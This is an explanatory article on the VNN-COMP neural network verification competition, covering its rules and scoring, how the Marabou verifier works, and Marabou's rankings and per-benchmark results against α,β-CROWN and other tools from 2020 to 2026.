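# Marabou and Stanford's Centaur group in the neural network verification competition VNN-COMP

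## What the competition asks of a verifier and how it keeps score

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) is a yearly contest, begun in 2020, between verifiers, which are programs that try to prove or refute stated properties of neural networks. A team from Stanford University's Center for Automated Reasoning (Centaur), the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and other institutions built the verifier Marabou and entered it each year from 2021 to 2024. The field exists because testing covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. For example, changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice can flip a classifier's answer. Testing can't rule out such a change, but a successful proof can, for every input in a given range.

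### A verification question

A verification question consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a property the output should have. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, write it as the claim that the network's output N(x) has the property for every allowed input x. A verifier looks for a counterexample, an allowed input on which the network breaks the property. If it finds one, it has falsified the property and returns SAT, because the conditions for a counterexample are satisfiable. If it proves that none exists, it has verified the property and returns UNSAT.

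The most common property is local robustness, which requires that a classifier still give the correct label the highest score however the pixels of a correctly labelled image change, as long as each changes by at most some small amount ε. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the allowed inputs form a box with 3,072 dimensions. Other properties concern, for example, an aircraft controller or a database estimate that should rise when its input rises. In the competition, an instance is one question about whether a network satisfies a property, together with a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances.

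A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it would settle every instance of the kind it supports. Searching for counterexamples by trial and error is incomplete, since failing to find one leaves the question open. Computing rough limits on the output is usually sound but also incomplete. The competition requires neither soundness nor completeness. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes an entrant called SobolBox that samples the network's outputs and returns UNSAT when it finds no violation; its developer describes those answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Completeness earns no points by itself, because the time limit stops every verifier long before it could finish the hard instances.

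### Why the question is hard

The most common nonlinear part of the networks in the competition is the ReLU, the function max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Fixing which of these happens at every ReLU makes the network a linear function and turns the search for a counterexample into a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ cases to check.

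In the 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex, Marabou's predecessor, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding such questions is NP-complete. Membership in NP is easier to show than NP-hardness, because one linear program confirms that a counterexample exists, given the right case. To show NP-hardness, one can translate 3-SAT, a known NP-complete problem, into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables by "or". If true is 1 and false is 0, the clause "a or b or not c" becomes a neuron that computes ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)), which is 1 if all three parts are false and 0 otherwise. An output equal to 1 minus the sum of all clause neurons reaches 1 exactly when every clause holds.

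The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so the network needs a second output to detect them. This output sums ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) over all the variables, and each term is 0 at a = 0 and a = 1 and positive in between. Any method that could quickly decide whether the first output can reach 1 while the second stays at 0 would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester based one of the competition's benchmarks, SAT ReLU, on a translation of this kind, with formulas of up to 100 variables.

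NP-completeness concerns the worst case. No known method is fast on every ReLU network, but the theorem doesn't establish how hard it is to verify the networks people actually train, which a competition can measure.

A toy network shows where simple methods fail. Suppose the input x ranges from −1 to 1, two neurons each compute ReLU(x), and the network outputs their difference, which is always 0. A verifier has to prove that the output stays below 0.25.

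Interval bounds, the method that needs the least computation, keep only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. Both neurons lie between 0 and 1, so the difference could be as large as 1 − 0 = 1, and the proof fails. These bounds don't capture the relationship between the neurons, which both receive the same x. The standard linear relaxation keeps part of that relationship by replacing the bent graph of the ReLU with the triangle around it, so that a neuron's value y has to satisfy y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ (x + 1)/2. For a given x, these limits allow a difference of at most (x + 1)/2 − max(0, x). This peaks at 0.5 when x = 0, which is tighter than the interval bound but still not below 0.25.

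The verifier then splits on the sign of x. If x is at least 0, both neurons equal x, so their difference is 0. If x is at most 0, both neurons equal 0, and so does their difference. Both cases meet the limit, which completes the proof. The split works because the verifier keeps track of the expression x; plain intervals would still give a bound of 1 on the positive half.

Computing limits layer by layer in this way is called bound propagation. Splitting the problem into cases until the limits suffice for a proof is called branch and bound, and the toy network needed one split. Brix and colleagues note in their overview that all three top verifiers of 2022 used branch and bound. The computation it requires grows exponentially with the depth of splitting that a proof needs.

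### Organizers, formats and machines

Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University posted the first call for participation on vnn-list, the field's mailing list, in February 2020. The early organizers were Johnson, Changliu Liu of Carnegie Mellon University and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University. Christopher Brix of RWTH Aachen University and others joined later, and the 2026 VNN-COMP website lists Johnson and Bak as general chairs. Many organizers also build verifiers that compete. Johnson belongs to the team behind NNV and Bak to the one behind nnenum. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists Haoze Wu both as a co-author and as a member of Marabou's team. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field. The safeguards are an automatic evaluation system and public result files, which let any team recompute the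 scores.

The first edition was a "friendly competition" without a winner. Eight teams ran their verifiers on their own machines, which had 4 to 40 processors and 16 to 756 gigabytes of memory, so their times could not be compared. Since 2021 the organizers have run every entry on rented Amazon machines of about equal cost, and each team picks the type that suits its method. From 2024 to 2026 teams could choose 64 virtual processors without a graphics processor, 32 with a newer graphics processor, or 8 with an older one. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022) report in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* that nearly all the machines on offer that year cost around three dollars an hour. Equal cost makes sense for a buyer, but it means the ranking compares each method together with the hardware it can exploit.

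Every network comes as a file in ONNX, a general exchange format for neural networks, and every property as a file in VNN-LIB, a small query language made for this field. A VNN-LIB file describes the counterexample. For the toy network the older version of the language would need two lines, with X0 for the input and Y0 for the output:

```
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X0) (<= X0 1.0)))
(assert (>= Y0 0.25))
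```

The correct answer is UNSAT, since no input satisfies both lines. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so teams wrote parsers that accepted slightly different languages. A query could also refer to only one network with one input and one output, so people had to combine two networks into a single file to compare them. Version 2.0, which Matthew Daggitt of the University of Western Australia announced in December 2025, removes that restriction. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) also gives the language a precise meaning and a way to state which number types a query assumes. The number types matter because verifiers often reason about real numbers while the deployed network computes with rounded ones. In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the main track came in both versions, and four others came in version 2.0 only.

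Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limits for its instances, which together may not exceed six hours. That allows six instances of one hour each, or 100 of 3.6 minutes. ACAS Xu is a set of 186 questions about small neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Verifiers originally took from seconds to days on each question, but under the cap each gets 116 seconds. "Unsolved" may therefore mean only that no verifier solved the instance in a minute or two on a machine that costs about three dollars an hour. The organizers make exceptions, and in 2026 two benchmarks had budgets of 15.0 and 11.5 hours.

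Teams fix their settings before they know the final instances. Benchmark proposers supply a script that generates fresh instances from a random seed, which the organizers encouraged in 2021 and made compulsory in 2022. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) scheduled the final rules for 1 May, the benchmark vote for 29 May and the final tool scripts for 30 June. The seed typically changes the images or input ranges but not the networks. According to the overview of the first three years, teams could tune their verifiers for each benchmark and, in practice, for each network. A high score therefore depends partly on tuning, and a newcomer who runs the same verifier on an unfamiliar network should expect worse results.

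### Points and penalties

The scoring was the same in 2024, 2025 and 2026. A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is SAT or UNSAT. An incorrect one costs 150. A timeout, a crash or the answer "unknown" counts 0. The organizers add up a verifier's points on each benchmark and scale them:

benchmark score = 100 × (points of this verifier) / (points of the best verifier on this benchmark)

The total is the sum over all benchmarks.

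Suppose a benchmark has 100 instances and the best verifier solves 90 of them without error. Its 900 points become a score of 100. A second verifier that solves 80 without error has 800 points and scores 88.9. If it also gives one wrong answer, it drops to 650 points and a score of 72.2. Five wrong answers leave it with 50 points and a score of 5.6, and a sixth makes its points negative. On a small benchmark, a single error can do this. The control benchmark cersyve has 12 instances, so eleven right answers and one wrong give 110 − 150 = −40 points. There seems to be a lower limit, although the written rules don't include one. In 2026 a verifier called Agate, whose output routine had a last-minute bug, had 955 incorrect or missing counterexamples and finished with a total of exactly 0.

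With this penalty, answering when unsure scores better on average than giving up only if the answer is right more than 15 times in 16, or about 94 per cent of the time. This assumes that someone catches every error.

Scaling scores to the best verifier affects how the rankings should be read. Each benchmark counts equally, so if the best verifier solves everything, one instance of cersyve is worth 8.3 points of the total and one of safeNLP, a text-classification benchmark with 1,080 instances, less than 0.1. The best verifier on a benchmark scores 100 even if it solved very little. A verifier that cannot read a benchmark's networks gets 0 there, so the totals favour tools with broad support. Brix and colleagues defend this as a useful incentive but concede that it may deter new teams.

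For most instances, nobody knows the right answer beforehand. In 2021 the organizers settled contradictions by majority vote, which would have let two faulty verifiers outvote a correct one. Since 2022, a verifier that reports SAT has had to submit its counterexample, and the organizers run the network on it. If the output violates the property, every verifier that returned UNSAT is penalized; otherwise, the verifier that returned SAT is penalized. The rule treats the two answers differently because checking a counterexample takes one run of the network, whereas checking that none exists would take a written proof, which the competition does not yet require. A false UNSAT therefore goes unpunished unless a competitor finds a counterexample.

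### Changes in the rules, and the two tracks

| Year | Wrong answer | Speed bonus | Contradictions settled by | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | no ranking | none | no ranking | 5 |
| 2021 | −100 | +2 / +1 | majority vote | 8, plus 1 unscored |
| 2022 | −100 | +2 / +1 | valid counterexample | 12, plus 1 unscored |
| 2023 | −150 | none | valid counterexample | 10, plus 4 unscored |
| 2024 | −150 | none | valid counterexample | 12 regular, 8 extended |
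| 2025 | −150 | none | valid counterexample | 16 regular, 9 extended |
| 2026 | −150 | none | valid counterexample, stricter check | 24 regular, 6 extended |

The speed bonus gave two extra points to the fastest verifier on an instance and one to the runner-up. It was dropped in 2023. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) record in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* that the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 100 to 150 points that year. Both changes favour caution, because a verifier no longer earns extra points for finishing in one second instead of ninety, and it loses more for a wrong answer. In 2021, a SAT instance that a simple attack could solve earned only 1 point.

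The stricter check in 2026 concerns rounding. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample that missed the stated limits by a small amount, so SAT and UNSAT could both be defensible on the same instance. Now the input must satisfy its limits exactly. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still earns its 10 points, but the organizers do not use that counterexample to penalise other verifiers.

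The competition has had two tracks since 2024. Each competing team casts one ballot on the proposed benchmarks. Benchmarks that at least half of the teams support form the regular track, and those with at least one vote form the extended track. A benchmark with no votes would go unscored, but this did not happen in 2024, 2025 or 2026. The organizers score both tracks, and the official places in the 2026 report follow the regular one. The competitors thus choose which benchmarks count most, and each team has an obvious reason to vote for those its own verifier can read. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that NeuralSAT entered only the regular track and placed second.

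## How Marabou works and where it has placed

Centaur, the Stanford group behind Marabou, develops automated reasoning programs, which decide whether a list of logical or arithmetical conditions has a solution. Clark Barrett directs the group, which also develops cvc5, a general solver for such conditions, with the University of Iowa. Marabou applies the same approach to neural networks. Its 2023 and 2024 competition entries list Haoze Wu and Barrett at Stanford, Guy Katz at the Hebrew University, and the Japanese cybersecurity company NRI Secure. Others have also worked on Marabou, and the 2024 paper on version 2.0 has over ten authors.

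### From a network to a list of constraints

Marabou turns a verification question into a list of conditions on variables and looks for values that meet them all. In the toy network from the previous section, a counterexample would have to push the output to at least 0.25. Each ReLU gets one variable for what goes in (a) and one for what comes out (y):

```
-1 ≤ x ≤ 1
a1 = x,  a2 = x
out = y1 − y2
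out ≥ 0.25
y1 = ReLU(a1),  y2 = ReLU(a2)
```

Everything above the last line is linear, so the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, can handle that part by itself. It assigns each variable a value so that the equations hold, then adjusts the values, keeping the equations true, until every variable is within its limits or it has shown that this is impossible.

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, extends the simplex method to handle the ReLU conditions. It temporarily allows these conditions to fail and repairs them one at a time. On the toy network, it might begin with every variable at 0. The output is then too small, so the algorithm raises y1 to 0.25. Now the linear conditions hold, but y1 no longer equals ReLU(a1), which is 0. Raising x to 0.25 repairs the first neuron but breaks the second, because a2 also rises while y2 stays at 0. Raising y2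 to 0.25 repairs the second neuron but returns the output to 0.

These repairs could repeat for a long time, so Reluplex counts how often it has repaired each ReLU and, once the count passes a threshold, splits the problem into two cases by the sign of that ReLU's input. One case adds the conditions a1 ≥ 0 and y1 = a1, and the other adds a1 ≤ 0 and y1 = 0.

The algorithm saves work over trying all 2ⁿ cases because it delays splitting, and many ReLUs never need to be split. This let Reluplex settle questions about the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each, although some runs did not finish.

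### Fixing neurons by their bounds

*The Marabou Framework for Verification and Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Huang and colleagues, 2019) presented Marabou as the successor to Reluplex. Marabou accepts piecewise-linear functions other than ReLU, such as the maximum of several values, and reasons about the whole network as well as single constraints. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the parts added since then.

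When reasoning about the whole network, Marabou mostly works out which ReLUs need no split because their input is never negative or never positive. It does this by abstract interpretation, which here amounts to bound propagation. One method it uses, DeepPoly, gives each neuron linear lower and upper bounds and traces them back, layer by layer, to the inputs.

Suppose two neurons compute x + 2 and x + 1.5 for x between −1 and 1, and a third applies ReLU to their difference. The first two values range from 1 to 3 and from 0.5 to 2.5, so interval arithmetic only shows that the difference is between −1.5 and 2.5, and the ReLU could be active or inactive. Writing both values in terms of x shows that the difference is exactly 0.5. The ReLU is therefore always active, and Marabou can rule out splitting on it before the search begins.

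Bounds can also let one split fix more than one neuron. In the toy network, the case a1 ≥ 0 forces x ≥ 0 and therefore a2 ≥ 0, which fixes the second neuron without another split.

No finite number of linear cases exactly describes a curved function such as the sigmoid. Marabou therefore encloses the curve between linear limits and tightens them around the points where a proposed solution misses the curve. It is complete for piecewise-linear networks, but it isn't guaranteed to settle every question that involves such curves.

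### The sum of infeasibilities

Repairing one ReLU at a time does not account for how each repair worsens violations elsewhere. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, replaced this approach with a search that measures the total violation across all ReLUs. Their method is the "specialized convex optimization procedure" in Marabou's competition entries.

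It starts from the relaxed problem, in which each undecided ReLU only has to lie in the triangle around its graph. If even the relaxed problem has no solution, the case contains no counterexample. If it has one, some ReLUs may still be wrong, and each has an error of

error = min(y, y − a)

Since the triangle guarantees y ≥ 0 and y ≥ a, this error is never negative, and it is 0 exactly when y = ReLU(a). The sum of the errors over all ReLUs is called the sum of infeasibilities. A relaxed solution with a sum of 0 satisfies every ReLU, so it is a genuine counterexample.

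The minimum in the formula makes the sum nonlinear, so a linear-program solver can't minimize it directly. Marabou instead guesses a phase for each undecided ReLU, using y as its error if the guess is "inactive" and y − a if it is "active". For any fixed set of guesses the total is linear, and the solver can find its smallest value. The search then flips one guess and solves again. It keeps a flip that lowers the total and sometimes keeps one that raises it, with a probability that shrinks as the increase grows, so that it doesn't get stuck at the first set of guesses that no single flip improves.

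If the second neuron in the toy network instead computes ReLU(x − 0.5), some inputs bring the output to 0.25. With both neurons guessed inactive, the total can't fall below 0.25. Changing the first guess to active lowers it to 0, at x = 0.25, y1 = 0.25 and y2 = 0. That input is a counterexample, which the search finds without a split.

In the original toy network, the smallest total is 0.25 for all four combinations of guesses, which fits the fact that no counterexample exists. On a real network the search can try only a fraction of the combinations, so failing to reach 0 doesn't prove that there is no counterexample. After a set number of rejected flips, Marabou stops searching and splits, giving priority to the ReLU whose flips changed the total most. It answers UNSAT only after ruling out every case.

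### Parallel runs

Cases are independent, so different processors can work on them at the same time. But nobody knows beforehand which cases are hard, so a fixed division can leave one processor busy for an hour while the others idle. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020) proposed Split-and-Conquer, which divides the question into cases and gives each a short time limit. A case that runs out of time is divided again, and the smaller cases get a longer limit.

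Split-and-Conquer can divide the input range, which suits networks with few inputs, or it can split on ReLUs. When splitting on ReLUs, it favours neurons whose input range is centred on 0. Splitting a neuron with an input range from −1 to 1 gives two cases that each cover half the range. With a range from −0.1 to 1.9, one case would be almost as large as the original question.

Marabou runs on CPUs, and for the 2023 and 2024 competitions its team chose the machine with 64 virtual CPUs and no GPU. It needs no licence, though the commercial optimizer Gurobi can speed it up. According to the entries for both years, Marabou uses a uniform solving strategy for a given query. NNV's team, by contrast, adapted its procedure to each benchmark in 2024.

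### Places from 2020 to 2026

| Year | Field | Winner | Marabou | Hardware (winner / Marabou) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8 teams, no ranking | none | did not enter | teams' own machines |
| 2021 | 12 teams | α,β-CROWN | entered, outside the top three | graphics processor / CPU only |
| 2022 | 11 teams | α,β-CROWN | entered, outside the top three | graphics processor / CPU only |
| 2023 | 7 tools | α,β-CROWN | 2nd | graphics processor / CPU only |
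| 2024 | 8 tools | α,β-CROWN (1200.0) | 3rd (751.0), 4th after rescoring | graphics processor / CPU only |
| 2025 | 7 tools ranked | α,β-CROWN | not ranked | graphics processor / – |
| 2026 | 13 tools from 11 teams | α,β-CROWN (2344.0) | did not enter | graphics processor / – |

The first edition of VNN-COMP was unranked, and its main goal was to standardize and share benchmarks, according to SAIL (2020), a research group at Imperial College London that entered two verifiers, Venus and VeriNet. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, by Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021), reports twelve participating teams, more than any later edition up to 2025 had.

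Marabou's best result was second place in 2023, when it faced less competition. MN-BaB (from ETH Zurich) and VeriNet, which placed second and third in 2022, did not return. One of the seven tools that competed, FastBATLLNN, handles only one special type of network and could enter only one benchmark. Marabou still finished ahead of four general verifiers: PyRAT, NeuralSAT (which had a graphics processor), nnenum and NNV.

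### The 2024 result and its correction

In 2024 Marabou scored 751.0 out of a possible 1200. α,β-CROWN scored the full 1200.0, which means no tool beat it on any of the twelve regular benchmarks. PyRAT came second with 1000.8. It ran on the same type of machine as Marabou, so the lack of a graphics processor can't explain the 250-point gap between them.

Marabou solved slightly fewer instances than nnenum (1,394 to 1,398) but finished 178.5 points ahead. All benchmarks count equally, so Marabou gained from competing on all twelve while nnenum competed on nine. Marabou's lead would have been larger without the penalties that reduced its score on the safeNLP benchmark to 0.

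NeuralSAT's official score that year was 0, which put it last. Its team had written the answers in a slightly different format from the one the scoring script expected, and the script treated correct SAT answers as wrong ones. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, had the same problem. Neither team noticed in time, since their answers looked correct when they submitted their tools and the organizers ran the scoring script only later. In an appendix, Brix and colleagues give the scores with the format repaired:

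| Tool | Official score, 2024 | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1200.0 | 1200.0 |
| PyRAT | 1000.8 | 1000.8 |
| Marabou | 751.0 | 751.0 |
| nnenum | 572.5 | 572.5 |
| NNV | 530.0 | 530.0 |
| NeVer2 | 262.3 | 262.3 |
| CORA | 251.7 | 439.5 |
| NeuralSAT | 0 | 1113.1 |

In the corrected ranking, NeuralSAT moves from last place to second, and Marabou from third to fourth. The list of participants in the same report still shows the official places. The official ranking is fair as a contest result because the published rules specified the expected format, but the corrected ranking is better for judging which program verifies more. The organizers planned to run the scoring script at submission and to count format errors as 0 points instead of as wrong answers.

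The report included the correction even though it was unfavorable to Marabou, co-author Wu's tool. Anyone can recompute both columns from the public result files and scoring scripts.

### After 2024

Marabou was not among the seven tools that Kaulen and colleagues ranked in 2025. Eight teams had submitted tools by mid-July, and one withdrew during the evaluation. The report doesn't name that team, so Marabou may have been submitted and then withdrawn.

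The organizers presented the 2026 results in Lisbon on 24 July, and Ladner and colleagues published the full report in November. Marabou is not among the thirteen tools it covers. α,β-CROWN won again, with 2344.0 points out of a possible 2400. Vibecheck, a newcomer, came second with 2278.6. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. PyRAT came third with 1813.6 and NeuralSAT fourth with 1725.5.

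Marabou's team still plays some part in the competition. Its benchmark on distribution shifts, which tests whether a classifier of handwritten digits withstands realistic distortions of an image, was part of the regular track in 2026. Wu, by then at Amherst College and VMware Research, co-wrote the 2025 and 2026 reports. The VNN-COMP website lists him and Hai Duong of the NeuralSAT team as the two report chairs for 2026. That year the organizers published the software that runs the evaluation, so anyone with a suitable server can now repeat a tool's runs as well as recompute its score.

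### What an overall rank can show

A tool's rank depends on which other tools entered and which benchmarks the teams chose that year, and both change a good deal. Comparing only the six tools that entered in both 2023 and 2024 helps show whether Marabou fell behind. In 2023 their order was α,β-CROWN, Marabou, PyRAT, NeuralSAT, nnenum, NNV. In 2024, with the format repaired, it was α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT, Marabou, nnenum, NNV. NeuralSAT and PyRAT had overtaken Marabou, while nnenum and NNV remained below it.

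This could mean that the others improved, or that the benchmarks suited Marabou less. Six of the twelve regular benchmarks in 2024 were not among those Marabou's team had entered in 2023, and four that it had entered had moved to the extended track, where Marabou has no score. Marabou itself may not have changed, since the 2023 and 2024 reports give the same commit (the identifier of an exact version of the code) for its entry. But some teams may not have updated that field. NeuralSAT's commit is also the same in both years, although its team describes major improvements.

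Scores can't be compared across years either. PyRAT had 83 per cent of the possible points in 2024 and 76 per cent in 2026. It did not necessarily get worse, because scores are relative to the best tool and the number of regular benchmarks had doubled. Brix and colleagues observed that networks and specifications grew larger and more complex in each of the first three years, so a tool could solve harder problems every year and still score lower. Benchmarks designed to track progress over time would help, but in 2026 the organizers still listed them as an idea for future competitions.

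Some patterns have held despite these changes. α,β-CROWN has won all six ranked editions, against different opponents and on different benchmarks, so luck in the choice of either is unlikely to explain its record. Tools without a graphics processor have also fallen in the rankings. Their best official place was second in 2023 (Marabou) and 2024 (PyRAT), third in 2025 (PyRAT) and ninth in 2026. Part of the last drop comes from PyRAT's move to a machine with a graphics processor, which suggests that its developers saw an advantage in using one.

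Marabou's results in 2023 and 2024 place it among the stronger general verifiers but well behind the leader. They don't show how it would compare with the tools of 2026. The total scores also don't show whether Marabou was somewhat weaker than the leader everywhere, or level with it on some networks and far behind on others.

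## Results on single benchmarks and the limits of scale

In 2024 Marabou matched α,β-CROWN on some benchmarks and fell far behind it on others. No later competition report has results for Marabou, so the tables Brix and colleagues published for that year are the best record of its limits.

### What the networks do

The 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have 300 ReLUs each but only five inputs, which describe where the two aircraft are and how they are moving.

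The Marabou team's distribution-shift benchmark joins two networks into one. The first takes an image of a handwritten digit and a short code, and slants the digit by an amount that depends on the code. The second classifies the slanted digit. The property to verify is that the label stays correct for every code in a given range. The combined network has 792 inputs. Presumably 784 are the pixels of a 28-by-28 image, which stay fixed, so only about eight inputs vary.

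CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are collections of small colour photographs in 100 and 200 classes. The competition's classifiers for them are residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. They have 17 to 19 convolutional layers and 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The property to verify is local robustness, and all 3,072 or 9,408 input values, respectively, can change at once.

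VGG-16, an older image classifier, is the largest network in the competition, with 138 million parameters. Its instances allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values.

The ViT benchmark has two vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and combine information from the patches through attention, a mechanism that language models also use. Because transformers are hard to verify, the proposers kept these small, with only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters.

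The safeNLP benchmark involves verifying a classifier with 128 hidden neurons. Its proposers took sentences, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, generated rewordings of each, and used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around the versions of each sentence. The verifier has to prove that the classifier gives the same label everywhere in that box. The proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers. A rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

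### Marabou's results in 2024

Each cell for a verifier gives its correct proofs first, then its correct counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Marabou | PyRAT | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 134 / 45 | 137 / 47 | 139 / 47 |
| Collins-RUL-CNN | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 30 / 32 | 30 / 28 | 30 / 32 |
| LinearizeNN | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 59 / 1 | 59 / 1 | 59 / 1 |
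| Distribution shift | 342,000–855,000 | 792 | 72 | 62 / 7 | 63 / 8 | 63 / 8 |
| TLL Verify Bench | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 13 / 17 | 15 / 17 | 15 / 17 |
| CORA | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 22 / 134 | 22 / 128 | 24 / 134 |
| cGAN | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 0 / 13 | 8 / 13 | 8 / 13 |
| MetaRoom | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 46 / 7 | 91 / 6 | 91 / 7 |
| NN4Sys | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 24 / 0 | 53 / 0 | 194 / 0 |
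| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 0 / 30 | 67 / 25 | 117 / 32 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 0 / 43 | 48 / 31 | 131 / 43 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 300 / 375 | 277 / 586 | 421 / 659 |

Marabou solved 179 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances. It also solved every instance of Collins-RUL-CNN, whose networks estimate how long an aircraft component will last, and of LinearizeNN, which concerns a controller for taxiing aircraft. It did worst on the residual networks and on NN4Sys, whose networks perform tasks within computer systems, such as estimating how many rows a database query will return.

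Almost all of the gap between Marabou and α,β-CROWN is in proofs. Outside safeNLP, where Marabou lost its whole score because of wrong answers, Marabou found 329 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 334, but Marabou completed 390 proofs to α,β-CROWN's 871. On TinyImageNet, Marabou found as many counterexamples as the winner and proved nothing. A search may find a counterexample early even in a large network, because one suitable input is enough, while a proof has to cover every input in the range.

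### How α,β-CROWN proves more

α,β-CROWN, whose development Huan Zhang leads at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, also combines bound propagation with branch and bound. It differs from Marabou in how it bounds each case. The toy network from the first section, which outputs ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, shows the idea. To limit the output from above, the verifier needs an upper limit on the first neuron and a lower limit on the second. The first neuron is at most (x + 1)/2. The second is at least αx for any slope α between 0 and 1. Together:

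output ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx = 1/2 + (1/2 − α)x

The right-hand side is at most 1/2 + |1/2 − α|. This is 1 when α = 0 and 0.5 when α = 0.5, which equals the best limit the linear relaxation gave. α,β-CROWN finds good slopes by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting all of them slightly in the direction that tightens the final bound. Every choice of slopes gives a valid bound, so the search can stop as soon as the bound is good enough for a proof.

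The β in the name is a multiplier that accounts for splits. Suppose a case assumes that a neuron's input a is at most 0. Then −βa is never negative for any β ≥ 0, so adding it to an upper bound keeps the bound valid. For example, if the upper bound is a itself and plain propagation shows only that a is at most 1, setting β = 1 lowers the bound from 1 to a − a = 0. The verifier tunes the β values together with the slopes, so it can use a case's assumptions without solving a linear program.

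It also adds cutting planes, which are inequalities that every real counterexample satisfies but some points of the relaxation do not. The 2024 version derives many of them from finished cases. For instance, let z be 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. If no counterexample has neurons 1 and 2 both active, the verifier can add z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 to every other case.

All this consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, which graphics processors do well. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, describes how the verifier computes bounds for many cases at once. Marabou has to solve a series of linear programs in each case to search for a low sum of infeasibilities, and those programs grow with the network. That is probably why Marabou completed no proofs on the residual networks, though the tables don't record how far it got before time ran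 out.

### Method or hardware

PyRAT's results partly test whether Marabou only lacked a graphics processor (GPU). The 2024 report lists both tools on the same type of machine, which had no GPU, yet PyRAT proved 67 instances on CIFAR-100 and 48 on TinyImageNet, while Marabou proved none on either. The comparison is not entirely reliable, because PyRAT's own entry describes "fast GPU computation" for larger ReLU networks, which that machine could not have provided. Either the listing is wrong or the description covers abilities that PyRAT didn't use that year.

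NNV's entry lists only a CPU. It still proved 90 instances on MetaRoom, which tests an object classifier against tiny camera movements, while Marabou proved 46, so part of Marabou's shortfall came from its method. A graphics processor hardly matters for small networks. On one ACAS Xu instance, nnenum, which also ran without one, took 5 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 22, while Marabou and PyRAT failed to finish.

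Hardware may still account for much of the difference between PyRAT's 67 proofs on CIFAR-100 and α,β-CROWN's 117. Nobody ran α,β-CROWN on the CPU-only machine for the competition, so the results don't show how much of the difference is due to hardware rather than method.

### What makes a network hard to verify

In 2024 α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances on VGG-16 but solved only 84 of 200 on the vision transformers, which have about 2,000 times fewer parameters. The benchmarks differ in more than their networks. The VGG-16 instances include changes to single pixels, and the six-hour budget allows an average of 20 minutes for each, compared with 100 seconds for a transformer instance. Even so, the results show that parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify.

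The number of inputs that can vary matters more than network size. A verifier can split the input range instead of the neurons. Halving each of five inputs gives 32 smaller boxes, but halving each of 3,072 inputs would give 2³⁰⁷². This helps explain why α,β-CROWN and PyRAT solved every cGAN instance, though those networks have up to 68 million parameters and some contain transformer layers. The TLL networks are also easier to verify than their size suggests, because most of their weights are 0.

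A large number of inputs is less of an obstacle to finding counterexamples than to proving properties. One benchmark from Collins Aerospace has 1.2 million inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved all six instances in 2024, but every answer was a counterexample. The 45 instances it solved on traffic-sign recognition were also all counterexamples, so neither result shows that it could prove properties of such networks.

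Larger perturbations usually widen the bounds and leave more ReLUs undecided, and each undecided ReLU is a possible split. A benchmark called ReluSplitter, which Kaulen and colleagues describe, isolates this factor. Its proposers rewrite a network so that it computes the same function with more undecided neurons. Suppose a neuron's input a always lies between 1 and 3, so that ReLU(a) = a and no split is necessary. One could replace a by

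2 + ReLU(a − 2) − ReLU(2 − a)

which has the same value but contains two undecided ReLUs. The behaviour of the network hasn't changed, yet the proof gets harder. Difficulty therefore depends on how someone wrote the network down as well as on what it computes.

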